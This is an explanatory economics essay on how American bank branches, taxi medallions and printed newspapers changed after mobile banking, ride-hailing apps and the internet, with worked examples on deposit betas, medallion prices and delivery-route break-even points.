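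The 6 percent figure comes from Fortune (2016), which also reported that bankers resisted closing more branches because they feared losing revenue. King had asked how a bank could get customers back into a branch any more than Borders could get them back into a bookstore. Borders earned money when people bought books, whereas a bank earns interest on a customer's balance even if the customer never comes in. A quiet branch can therefore still pay for itself if its depositors would leave without it.

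### More machines and more branches

American banks kept opening branches for decades while cash machines spread. The country had about 107 branches per million people in 1970 and 270 in 2011, according to Celent figures in ATM Marketplace (2013).

The economist James Bessen gives the standard explanation of why teller jobs survived the spread of cash machines. The machines took over much of a teller's routine work, so each branch needed fewer tellers and cost less to run. Banks responded by opening more branches to compete for customers, and the remaining tellers spent more time on selling and on problems a machine could not handle. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers per branch fell by more than a third, while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 percent.

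With a third fewer tellers per branch but 40 percent more branches, banks employed about 0.67 × 1.4 = 0.93 times as many tellers as before. Urban teller jobs were therefore roughly stable over those sixteen years, perhaps slightly down. Teller employment rose over the longer period since the 1970s, when few branches had a cash machine.

Bessen's case is a popular example of a cheaper input raising demand for the whole service, but banking law was changing in the same years. Many states had restricted where a bank could open branches, some limiting it to a single office, and banks could rarely expand across state lines. States and then Congress lifted most of these limits between the 1970s and the 1990s. *The Decline of Bank Branching* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, 2025) describes how large banks spread into new places by buying smaller banks and building branches. The number of banks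 fell from more than 11,000 before 2000 to about 4,000 today, according to *Where's The Bank?* (Adams and Sherlund, 2025), a Federal Reserve study. The number of branches kept growing until the 2008 financial crisis.

American figures alone cannot show how much of the growth came from cheaper branches and how much from new laws that let banks open more of them. Cheaper branches would have done little for a bank that the law limited to one building. The old laws may still matter. Arkansas has about 5.3 branches for every 10,000 households and workers, while the District of Columbia has 1.5, and Adams and Sherlund attribute some of the variation between states to past and present rules on branching.

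### The fall after the financial crisis

The number of bank and savings institution branches peaked at about 99,500 shortly after the financial crisis. Adams and Sherlund count 94,725 in 2014 and 76,742 in 2024, a fall of 19 percent in ten years and about 23 percent from the peak. Credit unions, which those counts leave out, kept about 20,000 branches throughout. Other counts differ by a few thousand, depending on which offices they include.

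Customers had moved toward mobile banking in the meantime. Adams and Sherlund cite a federal survey in which the share of households that mainly used mobile banking rose from 5.5 percent in 2013 to 48.3 percent in 2023, while the share that mainly used a teller fell from 33.3 to 15.1 percent. Even so, 67.9 percent of households used a teller at some point in 2023, down from 78.8 percent.

The pandemic sped up closures. Phone location data show that visits fell by 31 percent at large banks' branches and 15 percent at small banks' branches between 2019 and 2021, according to Narayanan and colleagues. Large banks closed nearly 8 percent of their branches in the year from June 2020.

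Net branch closures then fell from about 200 a month through much of 2021 and 2022 to 584 in the whole year from 2024 to 2025, according to *Bank Branch Closures Slow, But Shifting Demographics Cloud the Picture* by NCRC, a network of community groups that campaigns for banking in poorer areas. In the second quarter of 2026 banks opened 261 branches and closed 248. This was the third quarter in a row with a net gain, which had not happened since 2009, according to NCRC's *Bank branch trends for 2026 (2nd quarter)* (2026). Late filings could erase the latest gain, which was only 13 branches.

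Large banks are opening many of the new branches. JPMorgan Chase had a net gain of 116 branches in 2025 and plans to open 160 in 2026, according to Axios' *JPMorgan Chase to open 160 new bank branches in 2026* (2026) and American Banker's *The more things change* (2026). PNC is spending $2 billion on 300 new branches by 2030. Banks are following people and money to the South. In the year to mid-2026, Florida and Texas accounted for roughly half of the net gain in the Southeast and Southwest, while the New York area and other large northern cities lost branches.

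The grocery-store branches that the American Bankers Association expected in 1995 are doing worst. Nationally, banks opened 19 branches inside stores in the five quarters to mid-2026 and closed 96. Citizens, a regional bank, plans to close most of its supermarket branches and replace about half of them with separate buildings nearby. Its executives expect the new buildings to attract $20 billion to $30 billion in low-cost deposits (Kline, 2026, *Citizens to exit in-store branches, build standalones nearby*). Store branches existed to make transactions convenient, which phones now do better, but standalone branches are surviving for reasons other than convenient transactions.

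### Deposits that do not chase interest rates

The *deposit beta*, written β, is the share of a rise in market interest rates that a bank passes on to its depositors. If market rates rise by four percentage points and the bank's average deposit rate rises by one, β is 0.25. A low β means that customers leave their money in place although they could earn more elsewhere. The bank keeps the difference, a rent that comes largely from its customers' switching costs and inattention.

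Narayanan and colleagues used this idea to explain which branches American banks opened and closed from 2001 to 2023. They took the location and deposits of every branch from an annual federal survey and calculated each bank's β during three periods of rising rates, 2004–2006, 2016–2019 and 2022–2023. In these periods, the average β was between 0.17 and 0.23 for small banks and between 0.24 and 0.34 for banks with more than $100 billion in assets.

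To turn β into a value, the researchers estimated what each dollar of deposits is worth to the bank over ten years:

DF = (1 - β) × [1 - 1/(1 + r)^10]

DF is the *deposit franchise value*, the present value of paying depositors less than the market rate. With a long-term interest rate r of 2.5 percent, the part in square brackets is about 0.219. A bank with a β of 0.20 therefore has a DF of 0.175, or 17.5 cents per dollar of deposits, while a bank with a β of 0.34 has 14.4 cents. The original formula also subtracts the cost of running the branch, but the researchers set this to zero because they had no figures for individual branches.

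Banks do not publish a β for each branch, so the researchers estimated it. They first related each bank's β to the age, income, education and stock ownership of the people who lived near its branches. Banks with younger and better-educated neighbors had to pay more of the market rate. The researchers then applied the same relationship to each branch's own zip code, so branches of the same bank in different neighborhoods got different values.

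*How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, by Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, also compares branches of the same bank in the same year, so the quality of a bank's app cannot explain the result. Banks were more likely to close branches with lower deposit value. At large banks, an increase of one standard deviation in deposit value, after removing differences between banks and counties, lowered the chance of closure in a given year by 0.4 percentage points, against an average of 4 percent. The link grew after the pandemic, when an increase of one standard deviation lowered the chance by more than a percentage point, about a quarter of the closure rate. In recent years banks closed about 5 percent of branches a year where depositors were most sensitive to interest rates and under 2 percent where they were least sensitive.

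Depositors who ignore interest rates are the most profitable, but a bank new to the area cannot attract them by offering a better rate. Banks therefore opened branches where depositors do shop around. These neighborhoods had both more closures and more openings. A typical increase in deposit value lowered the yearly chance that a bank would open in a given zip code by 0.12 percentage points, from an average of 0.42 percent.

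Other explanations had less support. Growth in local mortgages and small-business loans hardly predicted closures, although closures may still hurt borrowers. In the latest period of rising rates, banks in counties with few competitors no longer had a clearly lower β, so customers' tendency to leave their deposits where they are seems to matter more than local monopoly. The Community Reinvestment Act had at most a small effect, since large banks were, if anything, slightly less likely to close branches in low-income areas.

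The study is better at explaining which branches closed than why the total fell. The researchers compared branches within the same bank and year, which excludes anything that affected all of a bank's branches at once, such as the very low interest rates after the financial crisis. They argue that technology caused the shift to decline around 2010. It probably caused much of it, but the comparison does not test that claim. Their measure could also reflect other features of educated neighborhoods, such as higher office rents, although the researchers cite earlier work that found no relationship between customers' characteristics and banks' running costs.

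### What a bank gains or loses by closing a branch

A branch's yearly margin on deposits is the amount deposited times the market rate times (1 - β), where β is the share of the market rate that the bank pays to depositors. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, speaks of branches that eventually hold $100 million or $150 million. At a market rate of 4 percent and a β of 0.2, a branch with $100 million in deposits earns a margin of $100 million × 0.04 × 0.8 = $3.2 million a year.

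When deciding whether to close a branch, the bank should count only the margin it would lose, because some customers would stay and use their phones. The table compares two invented branches. The running cost of $1.2 million a year for each branch and the share of deposits that would leave are assumptions.

| | Small town | Commuter suburb |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits | $100 million | $100 million |
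| β | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Yearly margin at a 4% market rate | $3.2 million | $2.8 million |
| Running cost | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Deposits that leave if the branch closes | 50% | 20% |
| Margin lost by closing | $1.6 million | $0.56 million |
| Gain or loss from closing | -$0.4 million | +$0.64 million |

Both branches make money, but the bank does better by closing the one in the suburb. Most depositors there already bank by phone and would keep their accounts. Depositors in the town care more about having a branch, so the bank leaves theirs open to keep their deposits.

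The share of customers who would leave matters more here than β. If the suburb had the town's β of 0.2, closing its branch would still gain the bank $0.56 million. In the study, too, a typical step in deposit value at large banks corresponds to a difference in β of only about 0.018. On $100 million of deposits at a 4 percent market rate, that is worth about $73,000 a year, a small sum to close a branch over. A low estimated deposit value probably also identifies neighborhoods where people no longer need a branch. The phone data support this, since visits to large banks' branches fell six points more in financially sophisticated areas than elsewhere. Adding visits and travel distance to the study's model reduced the estimated effect of deposit value at large banks by a little under a third.

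Whether the branch stays open also depends heavily on interest rates. At a market rate of 2 percent, the town's depositors still bring in $1.6 million, more than the branch costs, but closing it would lose the bank only $0.8 million and save $1.2 million. The bank would keep the branch only while the market rate stayed above 3 percent. This may help explain why closures peaked around 2021, when rates were close to zero, and slowed after rates rose. It also suggests that a long period of low rates would speed them up again.

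The example leaves out fees, loans, credit cards and the customers a branch may attract later. These matter most for new branches. The consulting firm Bancography estimates that a new freestanding branch costs about $3.5 million to build and takes four years to break even. Jennifer Roberts, who runs Chase's consumer bank, said that new branches were becoming profitable months ahead of a four-year plan and called them critical to winning deposits, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Wants to Open 160 Branches in 2026*.

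Technology also threatens banks' margin on deposits. Someone who can move savings in a minute on a phone has less reason to accept a poor rate. Narayanan and colleagues found that deposits were worth less to banks, on average, in 2022–2024 than in 2016–2019, with the largest drop at big banks and in densely populated areas. Banks still make money from deposits in the same way, but they may be earning less on each dollar.

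### The distance to the nearest branch

Although the number of branches fell 19 percent, the average distance to the nearest one rose only slightly. Adams and Sherlund measured the straight-line distance to the nearest branch from every populated census block, the smallest area that the census reports, in 2014 and 2024. The average rose from 0.33 to 0.35 miles in the densest urban areas and from 3.96 to 4.24 miles in rural areas, where it rose most. Part of this change came from households moving and from new block boundaries. With the 2020 population held in place, changes in branch locations added between 0.03 and 0.31 miles.

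Distances to the nearest branch barely changed because banks mostly closed branches that had another one nearby. Adams and Sherlund cite a study of closures from 2013 to 2018 in which the median closed urban branch was about 0.18 miles from a surviving one, and the median closed rural branch 0.64 miles. Mergers had created much of this overlap, and banks were much more likely to close a newly acquired branch if they already had one in the same zip code.

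Some places lost more than the averages suggest. The number of households with no branch within reach, defined as a longer distance in thinly populated areas, rose from 440,000 to 670,000. In small towns the distance to the third-nearest bank grew by about half a mile, so people there have less choice even if one branch remains. But most Americans can still reach a branch about as easily as in 2014, and for most of them a decade of closures meant fewer duplicate branches nearby.

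### The Netherlands and Britain

The number of bank branches per person has fallen twice as fast in the European Union as in the United States, according to Narayanan and colleagues. They report that the total is down by 85 percent in the Netherlands, with falls of up to 90 percent in Scandinavia, and they expect further declines in America. Dutch and American customers have much the same phones and banking apps, so access to the technology does not explain the gap.

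One explanation, from Narayanan and colleagues, is that phone-based payments spread faster in many countries than in the United States. A shop that takes little cash doesn't need to deposit it every evening. Interest rates also differed. The European Central Bank kept its deposit rate below zero from 2014 to 2022, which left banks little to gain from underpaying depositors, while American rates rose by 2.5 points between 2016 and 2019. Under the arithmetic used for the two invented branches, the European rates would have been a strong reason to close nearly every branch. No comparable estimate of β for Dutch depositors establishes how much each cause contributed.

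Britain also provides a test of Bessen's explanation. British banks introduced cash machines in the 1960s, as early as banks anywhere, and about 15,000 British branches have closed since the 1980s, according to the UK government's *Access to Banking Services*, an independent review published in October 2026. Cheaper branches did not lead British banks to open more. No British law had confined banks to one town or county, so the large banks already had national networks when the machines arrived and had few gaps to fill. American banks had large new areas to expand into once the law allowed it. Britain differs from the United States in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that lifting the branching limits did more to sustain American teller jobs than the cash machine did.

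American banks are still opening branches in places where they have few. JPMorgan builds them in states where it had few or none, and competes there with local banks for customers who have just moved in. When it entered British retail banking in 2021, it offered an app and opened no branches.

Britain has lost so many bank branches that a review has called for new regulation. More than three million adults regularly rely on in-person banking, according to evidence given to the review, and some estimates suggest that about 40 percent of consumers have lost access to a local service. Several banks have promised to stop closing branches for a time. Nationwide's promise runs until 2030, but HSBC's expires in 2027 and Barclays' in 2026, according to Which?, the consumer magazine. The review found such voluntary measures insufficient. It recommends a law requiring the larger current account providers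 to ensure reasonable access to in-person banking, with trials in 2027, and acknowledges that customers would ultimately pay for it.

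## Taxis after ride-hailing apps

Taxi laws have often limited how many people may sell rides. In New York, Chicago and several other American cities, a taxi needs a *medallion*, a permit named after the metal plate on the car's hood, and the law fixes the number of medallions. Ride-hailing apps such as Uber and Lyft, which send a driver when a passenger asks for one by phone, got around that limit. Taxis have survived, and passengers still pay by the trip at fares that regulators set. But New York's medallions now sell for about a tenth of their peak price, and Las Vegas taxis have lost half their trips.

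### A cartel that the city enforces

New York's limit on cabs dates from the Great Depression, when unemployed people took up driving, cabs crowded the streets and drivers undercut one another's fares. In 1934 about 2,000 drivers occupied Times Square to protest against low wages and corruption, and in 1937 Mayor Fiorello La Guardia signed the Haas Act, which capped the number of cabs. Anil and Ellison (2017), in *Regulatory Distortion*, point out that the drivers themselves demanded the cap. By the early 1940s the city had 11,787 medallions, and it kept that number until the 1990s while its economy and population grew, according to Bagchi's *A Tale of Two Cities*. In 2015 it had 13,587.

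When sellers privately agree to restrict supply, each can gain by secretly selling more, and high prices attract newcomers. A medallion system solves both problems, because each medallion covers one car and the city penalizes anyone who picks up passengers in the street without one. It is also legal, unlike the minimum fee schedules that bar associations once published. Real estate agents have kept prices high without a cap on licenses, but taxi owners depended on the cap on medallions.

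Defenders of the cap argue that free entry puts too many cabs on the road, so drivers wait a long time for passengers and earn little, and there is some evidence for this from the Depression. Critics answer that the rules mostly protect owners. A study that Anil and Ellison cite found that after Ireland lifted its limits in 2000, the number of taxis tripled and passengers waited much less, with no discernible drop in the standard of drivers or cars.

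The rent goes to whoever owns the medallion, who is often not the driver. Fleet owners lease their cabs by the day or week. An independent owner may hold only one medallion and has to drive a minimum number of shifts, but can lease out the remaining shifts. *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty* (Khalifeh, 2026) reports that most of New York's yellow cab drivers lease because they cannot afford a car and a medallion.

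### What a medallion is worth

Owners can sell their medallions, so the price shows what buyers think the future rent is worth. Write R for next year's rent, r for the yearly return that buyers want, and g for the rate at which they expect the rent to grow. Money due in t years is worth 1/(1 + r)^t of its face value today, so the price is

P = R/(1 + r) + R(1 + g)/(1 + r)^2 + R(1 + g)^2/(1 + r)^3 + …

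Each term equals the one before it times (1 + g)/(1 + r). If g is smaller than r, the endless sum comes to

P = R / (r - g)

The price of a taxi medallion reflects the rent buyers expect it to earn in the future, which economists call capitalizing the rent. Suppose a medallion earns $40,000 a year after all costs, buyers want an 8 percent annual return, and they expect the rent to grow by 4 percent a year. The price is then $40,000 / (0.08 − 0.04) = $1 million, which is close to what an independent New York medallion cost at its peak. About 69 percent of that price comes from rent that is more than ten years away.

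Now suppose buyers start to think that each year after the first, there is a chance p that the protection ends for good and the rent falls to zero. The expected rent then grows by (1 + g)(1 - p) - 1 a year instead of g.

| Yearly chance that protection ends | Expected growth of rent | Price | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% | $1,000,000 | none |
| 1% | 3.0% | $794,000 | 21% |
| 2% | 1.9% | $658,000 | 34% |
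| 5% | -1.2% | $435,000 | 57% |
| 10% | -6.4% | $278,000 | 72% |

A 5 percent chance cuts the medallion's price by more than half, even though the owner will still collect $40,000 in the coming year. Someone who had borrowed $800,000 to buy the medallion would owe almost twice its value.

### What the price predicted

In June 2014 a Washington Post headline said taxi medallions had been the best investment in America for years and added, "Now Uber may be changing that." Like many warnings of the time, it gave no date for the change and no way to measure it. Medallion buyers made a more precise forecast each time they agreed on a price.

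Uber reached New York in May 2011, but in Bagchi's sales records the price of independent medallions rose until 2013 and held steady until the middle of 2014. Fleet medallions peaked at $1.2 million. By the last quarter of 2016, the median price was $525,000 for independent medallions and about $625,000 for fleet ones. Chicago's medallion prices fell faster, by about 80 percent from $360,000 in 2013. Prices were lower in months when more people searched Google for Uber and higher when cabs took in more fares. Bagchi does not claim to have isolated Uber's effect, because New York also created a new class of street-hail cab in those years and no comparable city could serve as a control.

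With the invented rent of $40,000 and return of 8 percent, a price of $525,000 in 2016 implies that buyers expected the rent to grow by about 0.4 percent a year. Even that forecast was too optimistic. The average price fell to $79,106 in May 2021, during the pandemic, according to Chauffeur Driven's *In Depth with Daus*. If the rent had still been $40,000, that price would have implied that buyers expected it to shrink by 43 percent a year. It is much more likely that the current rent had collapsed as well.

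New York's medallions have recovered a little since. The price rose from $90,000 to $115,000 in the year to October 2025, according to the trade newsletter AutoMarketplace (*NYC Taxi Medallion Prices Climb 24%*, 2025). The city recorded 1,003 transfers in 2024, up from 777 the year before (citymeetings.nyc, *Current medallion values and TLC's role in the market*, 2025). In Philadelphia, five medallions sold for $15,000 each in September 2025 (Philadelphia Parking Authority, *Applications Completed in September 2025*).

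### Trips and pay

Las Vegas taxis made nearly 28 million trips in 2014 and a little over 13 million in 2024, a fall of 53 percent, according to The Nevada Independent's *Where are Las Vegas taxi drivers a decade after Uber and Lyft*. Uber and Lyft do not publish trip counts for the city, so outsiders cannot tell how many passengers the companies took from taxis and how many were new customers.

New York's taxis made 16 percent more trips in 2025 than in 2024 but only 57 percent as many as in 2019, according to the city's regulator, the Taxi and Limousine Commission (Hines, 2026, *Testimony of Acting Commissioner Evan Hines*). Uber and Lyft made over 243 million trips, up 1.7 percent, and taxis had roughly 15 percent of the market. AutoMarketplace (2025) attributes the growth in taxi trips to cabs returning to service and to trips booked through apps, including Uber's.

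The cap no longer limits the number of cabs in New York. About 10,390 yellow taxis were active in August 2025, while owners kept 3,196 medallions in storage. The number in storage had fallen to 2,971 by December (AutoMarketplace, 2025, *Uber Opens NYC Driver Waitlist as FHV Trips Rise*). With a fifth of medallions unused, an extra one should in theory be worth almost nothing. The $115,000 price suggests that buyers expect the trade to keep growing. City grants of up to $30,000 toward a wheelchair-accessible cab may also account for part of the price.

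Full-time yellow cab drivers in New York take in a median of about $60 an hour before expenses, up 20 percent from $50 in 2019, which is less than consumer prices rose. Full-time app drivers went from $46 to $61, partly because the city sets their minimum pay rate. Khalifeh reports the regulator's estimate that yellow cab drivers keep $40,000 to $58,000 a year after expenses but before tax. Their running costs have risen about 16 percent since 2022 and weekly lease payments 32 percent. The city has raised the taxi fare only once in fourteen years, in 2022. Regulated fares once shielded drivers from price wars, but now they also prevent drivers from passing on higher costs.

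### Comparing cities before and after Uber

Uber opened in different places at different times, so researchers can compare areas that had it with areas that did not yet. Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2024), in *Driving the Gig Economy*, linked the tax records of almost all self-employed American taxi, limousine and ride-hailing drivers for 2010 to 2016 with records of their other wages. They recorded when Uber entered each metropolitan area, starting with two areas in 2011 and reaching 70 by 2014. Their model estimates how much outcomes changed with each additional year of Uber's presence, allowing each area its own starting level and controlling for the calendar year, local job growth and the drivers' personal characteristics. Uber went to the largest cities first, so the comparison is fair only if nothing else changed the taxi trade there at the same time.

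To measure the effect on incumbents, the researchers followed people who were already driving in both 2009 and 2010. They split these drivers into two roughly equal groups, those who earned more than $12,000 a year from driving and those who earned less. The table gives the estimates for cities with and without a cap on taxis.

| | No cap | Cap, outside New York | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drivers entering the trade, for each year of Uber's presence, relative to the average rate | +65% | +78% | +53% |
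| Low earners' yearly chance of quitting, four years after Uber's arrival | +6.6 points | about +4.4 points | about +1.3 points |
| Low earners' yearly income from driving, four years after | about -$600 | no loss | slightly higher |
| High earners' yearly income from driving, four years after | about -$1,200 | about -$400 | slightly higher |

High earners were no more likely to quit after Uber arrived. In cities without a cap, they lost $1,200, almost 7 percent of their 2010 earnings. Drivers may have limited their losses by working more. Judging by the vehicle expenses they reported, those in cities without a cap drove about 80 more miles a week four years after Uber arrived, although the researchers consider this estimate crude.

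The number of self-employed drivers rose from about 176,000 in 2010 to 480,000 in 2015. Many newcomers drove only a little. New drivers in 2016 cleared an average of $2,110 from driving that year, and three-quarters of them also earned a wage from another job.

Incumbent drivers lost least where the law had protected their trade most. This may be because capped cities had many people who wanted a ride and could not get one, so the apps found new passengers instead of taking the taxis' old ones. Another possibility is that medallion owners had been collecting the extra profit created by the caps, which left drivers who leased their cabs with less to lose. The study does not test either explanation, but the fall in medallion prices fits the second. The tax records of yearly income leave out what owner-drivers lost when their medallions fell in price, and they end in 2016, before New York's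 medallion prices reached their lowest point.

Earlier studies relied on weaker data. Abraham and colleagues criticize one by Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Carl Benedikt Frey, which used a household survey of the fifty largest metropolitan areas. The study's figures for all drivers mix incumbents with people who joined after Uber arrived. Its figures for wage earners leave out most taxi drivers, because in 2010 about 163,000 were self-employed and 42,000 were employees.

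### How the apps avoided the cap

Most American cities defined a taxi as a car that waits at a stand or picks up people who hail it in the street. Cars booked in advance came under lighter rules or none. Uber's cars did not pick up street hails or wait at stands, so the company placed itself in the second group, even though a passenger with a phone could get a car about as quickly. It also argued that its drivers, as independent contractors, were responsible for following the rules.

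Anil and Ellison used Uber's choice of cities to find out which taxi rules had created rents. They collected the taxi regulations of 250 American cities, scored how strict each kind was, and estimated a simple model of Uber's profits from which cities it had entered by July 2015 and in what order. Uber entered cities earlier when their rules kept out new taxis or dictated how taxis operated. Safety rules, such as background checks on drivers, did not affect its choices. Uber seems to have gained from avoiding the rules that kept rivals out rather than from avoiding the cost of safety rules. A cap on taxi licenses can therefore attract a company that has found a way around it.

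Uber launched in Las Vegas in October 2014 without permission, before state law had a category for ride-hailing apps, and a court injunction stopped it a month later. Thousands of people signed a petition supporting it, and it returned in September 2015 under two new state laws. The laws classed the apps as "transportation network companies" and placed them under a different agency from the one that regulates taxis. The economist Judd Cramer told The Nevada Independent that the companies had expected people who liked the service to lobby to make it legal.

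New York restricted the apps more tightly. Their drivers needed the same kind of license as other professional drivers, which required a 24-hour course, an exam, fingerprints, a drug test and a medical check. Their cars needed commercial licenses. Abraham and colleagues think this explains why fewer people entered the trade there. In a more flexible version of their model, Uber's presence no longer raised entry in New York after four years. In 2018 the city also stopped issuing most new licenses for app cars and other cars that passengers book in advance. The number of licensed cars fell from 105,487 to 103,618 in the year to January 2026, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission (2026). The apps' cars now have their own cap, which is almost eight times as large as the taxis'.

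In Japan and Germany, passengers adopted ride-hailing apps without private drivers displacing the licensed trade. Japanese law forbids people to carry paying passengers in their own cars without permission, so Uber has mostly sent licensed taxis there. In 2024 the government allowed ordinary drivers to give rides under the management of taxi companies, in places and at hours with too few cabs. In 2015 a German court banned an Uber service that used unlicensed drivers. In Germany the company now works with licensed car-hire firms, whose cars must return to base between trips unless they have a new booking.

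### What the taxis kept

In New York, only medallion taxis may pick up people who hail them anywhere in the city, according to NYC Business' *Medallion Owner, Individual*. Ride-hailing apps made this right less valuable but did not take it away. It is worth most on busy streets, where hailing a taxi is faster than waiting for a driver to arrive.

Airports gave taxis another source of trips. Travelers arrive at a known place with luggage, and a fixed price reassures the many who do not know the city. A yellow cab from John F. Kennedy International Airport to Manhattan costs $70 before tolls and tip. Las Vegas introduced flat fares from the airport to the hotels on the Strip to stop drivers from taking long routes to run up the meter. The apps had already reduced this principal-agent problem by showing passengers the route and the price. But airport work can be slow, and one Las Vegas driver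 described waiting up to two hours for a passenger.

Taxis also joined the apps. Uber agreed in 2022 to offer yellow cabs to its New York customers, according to the Brooklyn Eagle (2025), and Las Vegas taxi companies have made a similar deal. These taxis get extra trips and keep their right to street hails, while Uber gets more cars that are already licensed. But the passenger becomes Uber's customer, and Uber can send the next trip to someone else.

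Public money helped some owners stay in business. Drivers in New York campaigned for and won a debt relief program, which reached about 3,000 of them, who owed more than $500,000 on average. Taxpayers and lenders absorbed part of the loss on medallions that the city had once sold as a safe investment.

### Driverless taxis

In 2016 Lyft co-founder John Zimmer predicted that driverless cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years, but in 2021 people still drove nearly all of them. Since then the technology has spread quickly in the places that allow it. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 American cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). In October it was adding nearly 250 square miles in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando,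 San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). It has also begun serving San Antonio's airport (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026).

*New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week in June. That is about a ninth of what Uber and Lyft provide in New York City alone, where Waymo is not allowed to carry passengers. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial trials elsewhere in the state, but she withdrew the plan a month later. Popa attributes the city's resistance to the mayor, labor unions and the taxi lobby.

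Lobbying has not settled the matter. Uber and Waymo together spent more than $15 million lobbying New York State officials in the first half of 2026 (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year Lobbying*). But $12.7 million of that went through an Uber-backed group that campaigned for changes to insurance law.

Safety is the usual public argument for keeping driverless taxis out, but the evidence for it has weakened. In July 2026 researchers at Hunter College in New York reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's for-hire vehicles, then retracted the study after Waymo pointed out errors. The corrected version found that Waymo's cars had 62 percent fewer crashes with injuries, according to *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026). However, Waymo's record comes from other cities, and New York's streets may be harder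 to drive. Federal rules are also loosening, and in July regulators cleared some robotaxis to operate without steering wheels, according to *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (ABC News, 2026).

States can also favor one entrant over another. A bill in New Jersey would require driverless cars to carry both cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Tesla's robotaxis use only cameras, so the rule would shut them out unless the company changed its hardware, according to *New Jersey's robotaxi bill could ban Tesla over lidar* (Popa, 2026).

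App drivers, the new entrants ten years ago, now ask for protection from driverless cars. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a union representing more than 70,000 drivers persuaded the Massachusetts governor's office to drop a provision that would have legalized driverless ride services. Illinois drivers have also said they fear for their jobs. *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo's cars were mapping Chicago while a bill to allow a pilot program stalled in the legislature.

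## Printed newspapers after the internet

American newspapers used to earn most of their money from advertisers. In 2000 advertisers paid them $49 billion and readers paid $11 billion, according to *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2021). About 40 percent of the advertising money came from classified ads, short notices offering jobs, apartments and used cars. Publishers kept the price of a copy low because each extra reader made their advertising space worth more.

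Several forecasters expected the internet to end printed newspapers, but the dates they gave were too early. Publishers still print thousands of titles, though they have lost most of their advertising income.

### Four forecasts

| Forecast | What it predicted for the United States | Due | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Crichton, 1993 | The mass media probably gone | 2003 | Wrong |
| Philip Meyer, 2004, as others reported it | The last reader of a printed paper | 2043 | Not yet due, and Meyer did not predict it |
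| Ross Dawson, 2010 | Newspapers "in their current form" insignificant | 2017 | Wrong on the date, right within about five years on Dawson's own measure |
| Jeffrey Cole, 2012 or 2013 | Almost all printed newspapers gone, except three or four national ones | 2017 or 2018 | Wrong, with about 5,400 papers left |

Crichton expected software agents to search databases and assemble a personal front page for each reader. In a less famous part of the same essay, preserved in an archive of predictions at Elon University, he wrote that consumers would want better information and would pay for it. The New York Times, which he had thought likely to fail, now gets most of its revenue from such customers.

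In *Newspaper extinction timeline*, the futurist Dawson predicted the year in which newspapers would become insignificant in more than fifty countries and regions, including the United States in 2017, Britain and Iceland in 2019, Germany in 2030 and Argentina in 2039. He explained in the notes that some news would still appear on paper, but he set no threshold for "insignificant." In *Review of the Newspaper Extinction Timeline*, Dawson (2017) defined the term as less than 2.5 percent of total advertising revenue and conceded that the American date was "definitely wrong." He thought the other early dates were also too early, and many of the later ones too late, since newspaper advertising in China had reportedly just fallen 40 percent in a year.

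Print newspapers fell below Dawson's threshold soon afterwards. The Pew Research Center estimated that American newspapers took in $9.8 billion from advertising in 2022, a little over half of it from print. Advertisers spent more than $300 billion nationwide that year, so printed newspapers received under 2 percent of the total.

Dawson says he meant the dates to alarm complacent executives, and he heard of many boards that used them that way. But managers at one South African media group used the timeline to justify doing little, because their own date was 2037.

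Cole, who directs the Center for the Digital Future at the University of Southern California, predicted that only the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and perhaps USA Today would keep printing for more than five years. An editor offered to bet $50,000 against the forecast, and Cole declined. In the 2018 column *Five years later*, Cole concluded that everything had been correct "except the timing." This concedes a good deal, because the forecast was mostly about timing.

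Cole attributes his error to not having foreseen that billionaires would buy newspapers out of civic pride or ego. Jeff Bezos bought the Washington Post, and Rupert Murdoch kept his papers although investors complained that they lowered the value of his film and television business. An owner who does not need a normal return can keep printing long after a commercial owner would stop.

### How a trend line became a prediction

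Meyer taught journalism at the University of North Carolina and wrote *The Vanishing Newspaper*. The Economist reported that, by Meyer's calculation, newsprint would die in America in the first quarter of 2043. In *The Elite Newspaper of the Future*, Meyer (2008) objected that readers had misunderstood the book. A straight line through the recent decline in everyday readership did reach zero in April 2043, but he did not expect publishers to keep printing until one reader was left. He wrote that the industry would "lose critical mass and collapse long before then." Self Financial's date of 2034 for the last American bank branch also came from extending a trend to zero.

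A newspaper collapses before its readership reaches zero because many of its costs do not shrink with its readership. Write F for the nightly cost of a delivery route, N for the number of subscribers on it, and m for what each subscriber brings in per copy after paper and ink. The route pays for itself only while N × m is at least F, so the publisher should drop it when N falls below

N = F / m

If a delivery route costs $60 a night and each subscriber brings in $1.50 a night, the publisher needs 40 subscribers to break even. A route that starts with 100 subscribers and loses four a year would take 25 years to lose them all, but the publisher would stop delivering after 15. Cole reasoned the same way when he guessed that publishers would give up once five or ten print readers remained on a block that used to have 20 or 30.

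Printing has similar fixed costs further up the supply chain. By April 2026 the United States had one newsprint producer left, and the price of newsprint rose nearly 18 percent in a year, according to *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), from the Local News Initiative at Northwestern University's Medill School. When some publishers stop printing, the rest pay more for each copy.

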